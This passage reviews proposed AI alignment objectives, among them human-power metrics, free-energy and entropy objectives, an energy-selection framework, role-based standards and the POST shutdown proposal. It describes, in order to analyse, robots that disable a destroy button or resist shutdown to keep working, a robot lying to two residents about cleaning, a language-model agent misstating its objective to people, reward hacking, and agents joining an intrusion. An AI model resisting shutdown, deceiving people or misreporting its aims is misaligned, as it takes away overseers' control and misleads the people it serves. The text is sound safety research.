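With $\beta_r=5$, if one action scores one bit higher than another, the robot is 32 times as likely to choose it. The robot doesn't fully maximise the score because any measure of power will miss something important, and full maximisation could drive the missing part to a terrible level. But this restraint weakens as the measured gap between actions grows. If an error makes a harmful action look 10 bits better than a safe one, the robot is $2^{50}$ times as likely to choose the harmful action.

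| Parameter | Effect of a larger value | How its value is settled |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma_h$ | More weight on goals that take longer | Between 0 and 1, given the simplest formula for capability |
| $\zeta$ | More weight on reliable goals | Above 1 by the axioms; 2 is a preference |
| $\xi$ | More protection for the least powerful | Above 0 by the axioms; otherwise free |
| $\gamma_r$ | More weight on later power | Between 0 and 1 by the axioms; otherwise free |
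| $\eta$ | More even power over time | Positive by choice |
| $\rho$ | More aversion to uncertainty | Positive by choice; 1 simplifies computation |
| $\beta_r$ | Closer to full maximisation | Free |

### What the robot would do

Heitzig and Potham derive several predictions from small models. One concerns how many options to offer someone who makes mistakes. If $\beta_h$ measures how consistently the person picks what they want, the best number is

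$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

A robot that maximised channel capacity would offer as many options as possible, whereas this one avoids overwhelming people. But it still tolerates a surprisingly high error rate. With $\beta_h=2$ and $\zeta=2$, it would offer Ana about six dinners, and she would get the one she wanted only 60% of the time, compared with 88% from a menu of two. As $\beta_h$ increases with $\zeta$ fixed at 2, the success rate at the robot's preferred menu size falls towards one half.

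Another prediction is that the robot will ask for confirmation. Suppose Ana wants it to do either A or B, makes a mistake in 10% of her responses, and loses 1% of a goal's value with each step of delay. If she fails to confirm an order, the process starts again. Her capability is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so it asks once. If she made mistakes 30% of the time, it would ask twice.

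This model assumes that the robot has bound itself to obey after the last confirmation and that it cares only about Ana's present power. Both assumptions matter for Byrnes's worry that a machine devoted to people's power would never let them use it up. The new measure partly addresses this worry, because Ana's capabilities depend on what the robot will do later. If it will stop her spending her savings, it can't count the things she would buy as attainable. But when she tries to spend the money, the robot scores only the situations that follow, in which the money is gone, so it may need to have committed earlier to letting her spend it. Heitzig and Potham show that the robot has a reason to make some binding commitments, since a rational person can plan better when they know what it will do. In their proof, though, the robot commits only to the policy it would have followed anyway.

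Their most important prediction for safety is that the robot will usually let people pause it but will disable a button that destroys it. Suppose Ana has $y$ bits of power when the robot is working and $x$ bits when it isn't. A pause button gives her one more bit, because she can choose whether the robot runs, and a destroy button would give her another. But she loses the robot's help only temporarily if she pauses it, and permanently if she destroys it.

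The published proof uses $y^{-\xi\eta}$ where the paper's own definitions give $2^{-\xi\eta y}$, so its numerical thresholds are unreliable. With the exponential form and $\xi\eta=1$, the robot prefers a working pause button to no buttons if

$$p\,\gamma_r\left(2^{\,y-x}-1\right)<1$$

where $p$ is the probability that Ana will have it paused at any given step. Suppose $p$ is 10% and $\gamma_r$ is 0.99. If the robot's help is worth 3 bits, it leaves the pause button working, and it allows the destroy button only if it expects Ana to press it less than about once in 1,700 steps. If its help is worth 4 bits, and it expects her to use the destroy button more than very rarely, it disables both.

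So the robot becomes harder to stop as it becomes more useful, or as it overestimates its usefulness. In an assistance game, the robot defers because the person may know something it doesn't. Here the robot learns nothing of that kind from Ana's wish to stop it, and treats the wish as just one more goal she might have. Heitzig and Potham expect a robot with this objective to become willing to accept correction, but this example is a good reason to impose that willingness separately.

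### Side effects

Heitzig and Potham also expect, without formal analysis, that the robot will follow social norms that help people attain their goals and will divide resources fairly equally. They acknowledge that it might also make people believe false things about each other. Suppose Ana and Ben would each keep their shared kitchen clean only if they expected the other to do so. The robot could falsely tell each of them that the other always cleans up, because a clean kitchen would let them both do more. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the gap between people's beliefs and the robot's own predictions.

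The robot might also gain power faster than people do, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. People could become too dependent on it, so Heitzig and Potham propose that it should plan as if it might break down or turn against human power at any time.

They add that it isn't clear whether manipulation or resistance to shutdown is undesirable here, since the robot would do these things only when they increased aggregate human power. This defence is weak because it assumes that the measure is right, and someone who objects to the lie about the kitchen is objecting to a measure that rewards it.

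### How human power relates to channel capacity

Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as channel capacity when the person makes a single choice and always picks the best action for their goal, every outcome is a possible goal, and $\zeta$ is 1. For example, the hall light that ends up in the wrong state 10% of the time has a channel capacity of 0.53 bits, while Ana's power over it is $\log_2(0.9+0.9)$, or 0.85 bits. The inequality can fail for someone who makes mistakes, because mistakes lower individual power but not channel capacity.

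A later paper connects the two measures more closely. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, consider somebody who watches what happens and tries to work out which goal the person was pursuing. *Goal revelation* is the average number of bits this observer learns. If there are $N$ equally likely goals and no two can be satisfied together, then

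$$B\leq\text{goal revelation}\leq\text{channel capacity}$$

The lower bound $B$ rises with individual power:

$$B=\log_2N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1),\qquad e=1-\frac{2^{I}}{N}$$

Here $h(e)=-e\log_2e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$, and $B$ is zero if $e$ is as high as the error rate of random guessing. For the hall light, $e$ is 0.1 and $B$ is 0.53 bits, so all three quantities are equal. A robot that raises human power therefore also raises a guaranteed minimum for channel capacity.

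A robot that raises channel capacity does not necessarily increase human power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two interfaces over three steps. The first lets a person flip any of seven switches that are unrelated to their four possible goals, but blocks the goals. The second freezes the switches but lets the person attain any goal they choose. Channel capacity is 9 bits for the useless interface and 3.7 bits for the useful one.

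Goal revelation can't replace human power either. Suppose someone reverses the wiring of the hall light switch, and Ana keeps pressing it as before. An observer who knows about the change learns just as much about what she wanted, but she now gets it only 10% of the time. People would normally notice and adapt, though both are harder with a complicated system.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Channel capacity and goal revelation agreed on the best state in 58% of environments, and goal revelation and $B$ agreed in 42%. Chance agreement would be about 2%, so the measures are closely related under the simulation's assumptions that nothing is miswired and every outcome is a possible goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the three is a safe objective by itself.

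### Where values enter

Human power leaves out what particular people want, but it depends heavily on the list of goals they might have. Suppose the robot can save either Ana's piano or her bicycle. If the list contains "play the piano" and "go cycling", the two count equally. If it instead contains a separate goal for playing in each of the twelve major keys, the piano counts twelve times as much. The axioms don't determine which list is right. Treating every state of the world as a goal would avoid writing a list, but the count would then depend on how finely the world model divides the world. A robot might also gain by influencing the list, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a companion manuscript on this problem.

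Heitzig and Potham hope to extract the list from language models, which have learned from text what people tend to want. The robot would then not need to ask Ana about her goals, but the method would still need data about human goals in general. They also suggest weighting each goal by how likely she is to have it and updating the weights as the robot observes her. This would stop lamp colours from counting as much as careers, and it would also gradually turn the objective into an assistance game.

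The model of human behaviour also depends on judgement and can introduce errors. It has to cover how people would pursue goals they may never have had, what they expect of one another and how often they make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model. If the model overestimates Ana's ability to read a contract, for example, the robot will count a contract she can't understand as an increase in her power.

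Someone also has to decide who counts as human. Each person who counts adds to the sum inside $P$ and so lowers the score, unless they are all-powerful. If Ana and Ben have 1 bit each and a child with 5 bits joins them, $P$ falls from 0 to −0.04. A robot that updated its list of people would therefore have a reason to prevent births, and to welcome deaths if the dead dropped off the list. Fixing the list to everyone alive today removes both incentives, but then people born later don't count. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind, which also arise for theories that maximise welfare.

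The axioms are value judgements too. On a forum profile, Heitzig describes his values as averse to risk and inequality, which fits the choices he and Potham made. But he also says he values the future as much as the present, whereas one of their axioms requires the robot to prefer that humans have power sooner rather than later. Evidently a person can find an axiom reasonable enough to propose even though it conflicts with his own values.

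### Tests so far

The 2026 paper contains no experiment. A planned companion paper would cover how to estimate the measures in large environments and test the approach, but it had not appeared by early December 2026.

The earlier version of the theory had one small test. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, simulated a robot and one person in a grid of cells, with a locked door between the person and their goal. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal and had no information about which one the person wanted. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help without specifying the person's goal. The simulation included only one person, so it couldn't test how the robot would divide power between people. The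 simulated person was also built to match the model of human behaviour.

Heitzig has also tried giving the objective to a language model, instructing an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to increase human power but not to maximise it. The agent could reason well about this purpose, but it often told people that it was trying to maximise their empowerment, and Heitzig isn't convinced that its actions follow the objective. He would prefer programmers to write the decision-making part of any dangerous system by hand, with learned components supplying its perception, predictions and evaluations.

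## Objectives taken from thermodynamics and the free energy principle

A measure of human power depends on a world model and a list of goals, and a mistake in either changes the score. Designers wouldn't need either one, or a theory of what people want, if they chose an objective that an instrument could measure on the machine itself, such as the energy it draws or the heat it gives off. The machine also couldn't improve its score by holding a false belief, although it could still tamper with the instrument.

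Most proposals that borrow terms from thermodynamics are not physical in this sense. In physics, the free energy of a system is $F=U-TS$, where $U$ is its internal energy, $T$ its temperature and $S$ its entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements fit its overall state. In AI research, "free energy" usually means a statistic of an agent's beliefs, and *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) traces the name to a similarity in form. A household robot might use 40 joules to carry a cup to the sink regardless of its beliefs about the cup, but its statistical free energy depends entirely on its beliefs.

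### Free energy as a statistic of beliefs

The free energy principle, proposed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it minimises *variational free energy*. Suppose an agent observes $o$, has a model $p(s,o)$ of how observations relate to hidden states $s$, and holds a belief $q(s)$ about the current state. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) gives the formula

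$$F=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln q(s)-\ln p(s,o)\right]=D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\right)-\ln p(o)$$

The first term on the right measures how far the agent's belief is from the one Bayes' rule would give. The second is larger when the observation is less probable under the model.

Suppose a robot considers it equally likely that Ana's bedroom is warm or cold. Its sensor reads "warm" 80% of the time in a warm room and 20% of the time in a cold one. After a "warm" reading, keeping the 50-50 belief gives $F=0.92$. Updating to the correct belief, an 80% chance that the room is warm, gives $F=0.69$, the lowest possible value. So far this is ordinary statistical inference, and nothing in it makes a warm room better than a cold one.

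*Active inference* extends the idea to actions. The agent favours plans with low *expected free energy*, which in a simple case is

$$G(\pi)=D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(s\mid\pi)\,\|\,p^*(s)\right)+\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[H\left(p(o\mid s)\right)\right]$$

The first term compares the states that plan $\pi$ would bring about with $p^*$, a probability distribution that represents the agent's preferences. Some versions define $p^*$ over observations instead of states. The second term penalises plans that lead to states with uninformative observations. Fuller versions of the objective also reward exploration.

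| Plan | Chance of a warm room | $G$ if $p^*$ is 90% warm | $G$ if $p^*$ is 90% cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the heater | 80% | 0.54 | 1.86 |
| Open the window | 20% | 1.86 | 0.54 |

Swapping the preferences reverses the robot's choice, although its knowledge of heaters and windows stays the same. The distribution $p^*$ therefore serves as a reward function, and someone has to supply it. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), a tutorial on a robot control method, equates these preferences with the method's "goal function".

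Writing goals as probabilities can also produce odd results. A perfect heater would score 0.61 here, worse than the heater that fails a fifth of the time, because the formula rewards matching $p^*$. A designer who writes 90% to express a strong preference for a warm room is in effect asking for a cold one a tenth of the time.

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, observe that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify this distribution. Some treat the reward signal of an existing task as the agent's preferred observation. Torresan and colleagues compared four specifications in a grid navigation task. Agents given intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their environment worked.

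A defender can reply that a separate preference distribution isn't essential. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) points to versions in which the agent prefers observations that are probable under its own model. This makes sense for an animal because evolution has shaped its expectations around the conditions it needs to survive. A robot has no such history. If it learned what is normal by watching Ana's thermostat, it would be using preference data, and it still couldn't tell whether she likes a cold bedroom or can't afford to heat it.

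### Causal entropic forces

An older proposal seemed to need no preferences at all. In 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer defined *causal path entropy*, $S_c$, which measures the variety of paths a system could follow from its present state $X$ over a time horizon $\tau$. They then imagined a force that pushes the system towards states with more varied futures:

$$\mathbf{F}_c=T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)$$

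The "temperature" $T_c$ sets the strength of the force. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes the principle as giving every available future path the same probability, which makes the entropy the logarithm of the number of paths. If moving left leaves eight paths open and moving right leaves two, the entropies are 2.08 and 0.69, so the force pushes left.

Their best-known demonstration was a simulated cart with a hinged pole. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the force keeps the pole upright because that position leaves the most future choices. Balancing a pole is a standard exercise in control engineering, and engineers normally have to specify the upright position as the target.

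Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the stated principle can't explain this result. The simulation's random disturbances are equally strong wherever the cart and pole are. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps, so if each step contributes 1.42, ten steps contribute 14.2 whether the pole starts upright or fallen. Since the force comes from differences in entropy, there is no force in this case. Kappen allowed that hidden variables might explain two of the other demonstrations, but not this one. If he is right, the pole stayed up because of some feature of the calculation that the principle leaves out.

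Even if the force works as described, it preserves the machine's own options. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that a utility-maximising agent also has a reason to reduce its competitors' options. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) reports that populations of simple agents following path entropy form spatial patterns, but this result gives no evidence about how such agents would treat people.

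### Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy

Kiefer (2025) treats these ideas as all being ways of maximising entropy under constraints. An agent that maximises its own empowerment, for example, seeks outcomes that are varied but still under its control. Active inference adds preferences as a further constraint. Without preferences, minimising expected free energy reduces to seeking information.

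The most radical member of the family, *maximum occupancy*, rewards an agent only for the variety of its actions and the states that follow. Suppose only actions count, and each day counts for 90% as much as the day before. An agent with two equally likely choices every day forever earns a total reward of $10\ln2$, or 6.9. An agent that has sixteen equally likely choices on one day and then dies earns $\ln16$, or 2.8. The agent therefore avoids dying, although nobody gave it that goal. Kiefer calls this a "survival instinct" and argues that it explains why such agents appear to pursue goals. Maximum occupancy is a useful account of curiosity and self-preservation, but it is worrying as an alignment objective because an agent that values its own future variety has a reason to resist being switched off.

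*Maximal Algorithmic Caliber and Algorithmic Causal Network Inference* (2020) raises the more basic problem that free energy principles defined over paths apply equally to unintelligent systems, so they restate how physics works. One has to add an intelligent system's goals to describe what is special about it.

### The case for a machine driven by its own physics

*On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, August 2025) makes the strongest case for taking the physics literally. Kiefer argues that a machine can share human values only if it can value anything at all, and that valuing anything requires its thermodynamics to implement its thinking directly.

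Engineers build digital circuits so that small fluctuations don't turn a one into a zero. A program's behaviour therefore doesn't depend on its hardware's tendency towards disorder, and the program could run just as well on another machine. Kiefer compares the program to a sign made of flaming letters, where the message depends on the letters' shape and any other light source could replace the fire. According to Kiefer, living brains use their internal noise to represent uncertainty and generate action. He connects this with "mortal computation", information processing in which the software can't outlive its hardware.

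Kiefer uses this difference to explain reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in ways its designers didn't intend. A simulated agent evaluates every plan by its current reward function, including plans to change that function, so it has no basis for rejecting a plan to hack it. People can revise their drives, for example by changing their habits. Kiefer attributes this flexibility to entropy in the brain's control system and concludes that "entropic motivation is at least necessary for genuine alignment".

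The step from valuing to behaving well is weak. A household may be content with a robot that reliably avoids harm, whether or not the robot values anything. Kiefer would answer that such a robot may become unreliable in unfamiliar situations. That is a fair worry about current systems, but people have the kind of brain he describes, and they still become addicted to drugs and harm one another.

He is also candid about how little the condition guarantees. On his account, plankton are deeply aligned with human beings. Agreement about concrete values depends on further things, such as culture and learning history, about which he says he has little to offer. The mathematics points the same way. If an agent's model treats all $n$ states as equally likely, free energy becomes

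$$F=\ln n-H(q)$$

and minimising it simply maximises entropy. No particular state is better than another until someone or something adds constraints, and Kiefer accepts that specific values are constraints. He offers a philosophical argument and reports no experiment.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) traces values to the struggle of living things against dissipation, but stresses that the resulting drive serves the organism's own survival, growth and reproduction. He thinks language models have no motive to dominate people, because they lack that drive and absorb human values from text. His argument gives a reason to avoid building machines that have the drive.

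His warning about survival drives seems right, but his reassurance about language models goes too far. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, even though the agents had no metabolism to protect.

### An energy rule that never mentions people

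In May 2026, Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, proposed using an energy budget to select machines instead of giving them an objective. His framework, RECLAIM, would place small neural networks on a grid through which data flow. Each network, or unit, predicts the data that will arrive next. Its energy changes at every step according to

$$E_{t+1}=E_t+\alpha C_tV_t-\beta K_t-\gamma,\qquad C_t=\frac{V_{\text{in}}}{V_{\text{repr}}}\,e^{-\text{error}}$$

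Here $V_t$ is the volume of data processed, $K_t$ the amount of computation and $\gamma$ the energy a unit uses just to exist. $V_{\text{in}}$ is the size of the input and $V_{\text{repr}}$ the number of active nodes, so a unit gains the most energy by predicting accurately with few active nodes. A unit that runs out of energy disappears, and one with a large surplus produces a mutated copy.

Zare argues that this removes the gap that reward hacking exploits. A reward model is a proxy for human satisfaction, but the energy equation is not a proxy for anything, because it is "the complete specification of the physics". There is also no human evaluator for units to flatter. Zare answers the objection that the equation is just a scoring function under another name by contrasting a teacher marking an exam, who applies a human standard, with gravity, which selects without any purpose.

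But designers would build RECLAIM to get intelligent machines, and a unit can survive without becoming intelligent. Zare calls the ratio of input size to active nodes an "efficiently computable proxy" for compression, and he adds rules to stop units from exploiting it. One of these rules seems to fail. Suppose $V_{\text{in}}=V=16$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=2$, and that the computation penalty is 1 for a four-node unit and 0.05 for a single node.

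| Unit | Error | $C$ | Energy gained | Total cost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four nodes, good predictions | 0.5 | 2.43 | 3.88 | 3 | +0.88 |
| Four nodes, bad predictions | 2 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 3 | −2.13 |
| One node, mediocre predictions | 1 | 5.89 | 9.42 | 2.05 | +7.37 |

The single node gains the most by a wide margin. Zare's condition for preventing this is $\alpha V_{\text{in}}e^{-\text{error}}<\gamma$, where the error is that of a trivial strategy. The condition is met here (0.59 < 2), but it omits the factor $V$ that appears in the energy equation. Designers could correct the condition, but they would be doing so to make the rule produce what they had hoped for.

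A deeper objection is that leaving out human intent also leaves a machine with no reason to protect people. Zare compares a unit to a river, which follows the terrain without hacking it, but a river can still flood a village. He hopes to create "conditions under which harmful behavior is energetically unsustainable", but the equation penalizes only computation. If a unit could control Ana's lights, it might keep them off to make its camera images easier to predict. To penalize that, the designers would have to define harm, and their definition would be a proxy for what people care about.

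Zare replies that researchers would still control the environment, including the data, energy costs and mutation rate. He admits that this control is indirect, that safety isn't guaranteed, and that complex units might develop goals of their own. He has not tested the framework. He makes six predictions, including that units will specialise and avoid random noise, but none is about how they would treat people. The energy in RECLAIM is also a number in a simulation, so it is no more physical than the free energy of a belief.

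### When selection favours helping people

Selection could still favour machines that help people if people control something the machines need. Lo and Zhao (November 2026) work out when this would happen. In their model, copies of an AI system that share weights and infrastructure form a lineage. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either puts all its resources into replication or devotes a fraction $c$ of them to a service to people, which they count as alignment. With probability $p$, a failure hits the whole lineage. People then restore aligned copies with probability $s$ and the others with probability $1-s$.

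If people offer only restoration, and $s$ is above one half, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

$$f=\frac{p}{c}-\frac{1-p}{2s-1}\left[(1-s)+\frac{h_A}{h_H}\right]$$

with negative values counting as 0 and values above 1 counting as 1. The ratio $h_A/h_H$ compares the lineage's ability to restore itself with people's ability to restore it. Alignment works like insurance. It slows growth in normal times but helps the lineage recover after a failure that would otherwise hit every copy at once. The table uses $p=0.02$ and $c=0.10$.

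| How accurately people target restoration ($s$) | Self-restoration relative to human help | Aligned share favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0 |

Rewards in normal times can have a much larger effect. With perfect targeting, an extra reward equal to 10% of a copy's normal yield would make up for what the copy loses by helping, and selection would favour full alignment. Benefits that reach every lineage equally have no such effect, because selfish lineages gain as much as helpful ones. If people restore copies at random, the model predicts no alignment. RECLAIM has no human evaluators, so nothing in it would direct resources towards units that help people.

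Lo and Zhao also show how favourable conditions can disappear. A lineage may put resources into restoring itself, or the AI population may grow until human help is spread too thinly to matter. Evaluating AI systems takes effort, and people who don't do it may still share the benefit. Even when some alignment survives, it may be too little to sustain the human population. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, only 52% reached the required level of alignment within ten human generations.

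Under the model's assumptions, machines that can't restore themselves at all can't drive the human population to zero, because a shrinking human population leaves them increasingly vulnerable to failures. This supports keeping AI systems dependent on resources that people control, whatever the systems' objectives are. Lo and Zhao present the thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the parameters. The model also leaves out systems that understand the selection pressure and plan around it.

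A defender of energy-based alignment could accept all this and use human-controlled energy as the reward. This would still rely on preference data, because people would have to judge whether a system had helped them, though that is easier than writing down everything they value. With the numbers in the table, those judgements would have to be right more than about 85% of the time before selection favoured any alignment through restoration alone.

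## The view that no single objective should be sought

The machine's task is to score highly on one function, whether that function comes from ratings, idealised reflection or a measure of human power. People then depend on the function leaving out nothing important, and Eckersley's cycles suggest that no function could fit all of their firm judgements. Some researchers conclude that developers should stop looking for the right function and instead ask what a system's job requires and what the system must never do.

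### Standards for social roles

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues call the dominant approach "preferentist" and divide it into four claims. The first is that people act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function. The second is that rational agents maximise expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The third is that a system aligned with one person maximises the satisfaction of that person's preferences. The fourth is that a system aligned with many people does the same for their combined preferences. Most alignment methods, including reward models and assistance games, assume at least two of these claims.

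Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the first claim by arguing that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which a single score discards. Suppose Ana has to choose between visiting her mother and finishing a job application. Loyalty and ambition both matter to her, and she may have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If she visits her mother, a utility function fitted to that choice will contain such a rate anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest keeping several scores or leaving some options unranked. A reward that depends only on the present state also can't represent a wish about a sequence of events, such as feeding the cat twice a day but not three times, unless the state records earlier meals.

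They argue, against the second claim, that agents can avoid exploitation without ranking every pair of options. Expected utility theory also does not specify which preferences are acceptable, so a sadist with consistent preferences satisfies it.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning each AI system with the standards appropriate to its social role, such as the criteria of a narrow tool's task or, for a general-purpose assistant, the ideal of a good assistant. It argues that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these standards.

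Suppose Ana wants the household robot to open a letter addressed to Ben. She values this at 5, and Ben would lose 4. A robot aligned with Ana opens the letter, and so does one that maximizes the sum of their preferences. A robot that follows a role-based standard treats other people's post as a good household assistant would. It leaves the letter sealed, because Ben would be unlikely to agree to a standard that let whichever resident most wanted to read his letters do so.

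On this view, an action is correct if it meets the standard for the system's role, and the standard is correct if the people concerned agree to it. Ben's refusal counts for more here than in a sum of gains and losses, where a large enough gain to Ana would always outweigh it. But if agreement has to be unanimous, one resident can block any standard, and if it doesn't, someone has to choose the voting rule. People with more bargaining power may also get better terms. Existing roles suit workers of roughly human ability, so the duties of a good secretary give little guidance for a system that runs as ten thousand copies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their arguments as a research agenda and don't claim that any of them is decisive.

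Agreed standards also need input from people, though of a different kind from ratings. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows why choices alone are a poor source of principles. In one example, a user tells a language model, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two replies politely ask for clarification, and the annotator prefers the longer one because the shorter one seemed dismissive in asking the user to rephrase in English. Someone who saw only the choice might guess that the annotator likes detail.

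Their method uses a language model to turn people's stated reasons and general values into candidate principles. It groups similar candidates, summarises each group and selects the most representative or predictive results. People overwhelmingly preferred the resulting list of principles to one inferred from choices alone. Models trained on the two lists performed about equally on benchmarks, although the one trained on the preferred list put more emphasis on ethics and safety. The method is a better survey than a set of ratings, but it isn't a negotiation, because contributors don't have to answer each other's objections.

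### Motivations that apply to actions

Role-based standards mostly constrain how a system acts, which may make them easier to get right than a goal for the whole future. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues against a central claim of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares expect current training methods to give AI systems a messy mix of strange drives that would be catastrophic in a powerful system. Carlsmith agrees that such drives would be disastrous in a machine that optimised its long-term goals extremely hard, and he thinks that even small flaws in human-like goals could be too.

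But Carlsmith thinks developers should instead build a system that follows instructions safely. The most important motivation for this is a disposition to reject *rogue* options, such as seizing control or escaping oversight. Because this disposition applies to actions, the system doesn't have to care about the same future as people do. It also doesn't have to think about those options in human terms, as long as it behaves safely whenever it has an opportunity to go rogue. He compares this with image classifiers, which are reliable enough for many uses even though they make mistakes no human would make.

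This is a good reply to the argument from the complexity of value, because Yudkowsky's thought experiments concern machines that decide what the future should contain. The comparison with image classifiers is weaker. A classifier doesn't search for images that will fool it, whereas a capable planner searches through possible actions and may find a harmful one that its disposition doesn't rule out. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, known as the *nearest unblocked strategy*. He adds that strange motivations make it harder to predict how a system will behave in new situations, and that relying on them in machines smarter than people seems extremely dangerous. He is optimistic mainly about systems of intermediate ability, which could help researchers make the next generation safe.

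### A theorem about shutdown

If safety depends on rejecting particular actions, some of the necessary conditions might be derived from first principles. Resisting shutdown is a natural test case. A robot in an assistance game may stop deferring to humans once it is confident enough, and a robot that maximises human power may disable a button that would destroy it.

The POST-Agents Proposal of 2025 tries to make shutdown safe even if an agent's other goals are wrong. It treats each possible life of an agent as a *trajectory*, which ends when the agent shuts down. Developers would train the agent to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), so it would have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Preferences here are defined by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them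 at random.

No single utility function can represent such an agent. For example, someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefer mint with chips to plain mint. A utility function would have to give pistachio the same score as both kinds of mint, so the two kinds of mint would have equal scores even though the person prefers one of them.

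The argument that POST prevents resistance has four steps:

1. Under some further conditions, POST extends to gambles. The agent also lacks a preference between two gambles if no length of life is possible under both.
2. A competent agent won't pay to shift probability between options when it has no preference among them. Someone who likes five ice cream flavours equally won't bribe the seller to bias a wheel that picks one.
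3. These two conditions imply *neutrality*. Suppose two actions leave the same lengths of life possible, and the first is at least as good as the second for every length and better for at least one. The agent then always chooses the first, however the two actions change the chances of each length.
4. If every way of resisting shutdown is worse in this sense than some available way of allowing it, the agent never resists.

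Suppose a badly designed robot cares only about how many cups it washes. Ana is about to switch it off. Resisting would take the time it needs to wash one cup.

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Cups if shutdown is early | Cups if shutdown is late | Expected cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of cups resists shutdown. A neutral robot compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each time of shutdown. Allowing it yields one more cup in either case, so the robot lets Ana switch it off. A stronger form of the condition makes the robot maximise expected utility as if it were certain it couldn't affect when it shuts down, which lets it make ordinary trade-offs in its work.

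The theorem depends on resistance using resources that the agent could have put toward its goals. This is usually true, because resistance takes time or energy. One exception is accidental resistance, as when a machine builds a factory on top of its own off switch because the site is convenient. Putting several switches in different places would make this unlikely to matter.

A harder exception arises if the robot would take surviving a struggle as evidence of its own power. Suppose it expects to wash 10 cups if it resists and survives until the later time. Resisting is then better if shutdown comes late and worse if it comes early, so neutrality doesn't rule it out. According to the proposal, surviving after almost no effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the robot would make only a token effort. In one example, this raises its chance of surviving past the early shutdown from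 10% to 10.01%. This argument depends on token efforts failing, but a very capable machine might be able to disable a switch with one command.

Such an agent could also make a series of trades that leaves it worse off, because its preferences have gaps. Eckersley's machine had the same problem with incomparable plans. The agent can avoid this by making a plan and keeping to it.

Developers can encourage POST by reducing an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length, while preventing it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. The agent then earns the most reward by choosing lengths at random. This has worked in simple reinforcement learning agents, but nobody knows yet whether it will work in a frontier model. Developers would also need to distinguish shutdown from breakdown. If falling downstairs counted as the end of a trajectory, a neutral robot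 would make no effort to avoid the stairs.

POST is among the best candidates for a part of alignment that can be derived from first principles, because the condition doesn't mention any human value and the theorem shows what it achieves. It still rests on the normative assumption that people should be able to switch machines off. It also does nothing to improve the machine's conduct while it is running, so a POST agent with terrible goals could do a great deal of damage before anyone switches it off. The proposal therefore makes POST a third line of defence, after giving the agent good goals and training it to avoid resisting shutdown.

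### Whether prohibitions are easier to specify than preferences

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, makes a more general case for constraints. He argues that no finite set of comparisons can fully capture preferences, because they depend on context and on one another. For example, the best level of detail in an answer depends on the reader's expertise, which also affects what counts as concise. He considers prohibitions discrete, independent of one another and checkable. Each new prohibition removes some responses and never restores any, so he concludes that enough of them should leave only acceptable responses.

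His evidence comes from existing training methods. In one, developers penalised a language model's wrong answers in mathematics without rewarding its right ones, and the model did as well as models trained with both signals. This shows that negative feedback can be very effective, but the model had already learned from human text which answers were plausible, and penalising errors moved probability towards those answers. Many moral questions also lack the clear errors found in mathematics.

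The claim that prohibitions converge needs the further assumption that each rule removes a larger share of the bad options than of the good ones. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to clear Ana's table, of which 10 are good. If each new rule removes half of the remaining bad ways and a tenth of the good ones, then after ten rules there will be about one bad way and three or four good ones. If each rule instead removes a tenth of both, the set still shrinks, but 99% of the remaining ways will be bad however many rules there are. A robot may also satisfy every prohibition by doing nothing, so prohibitions alone may not get the table cleared.

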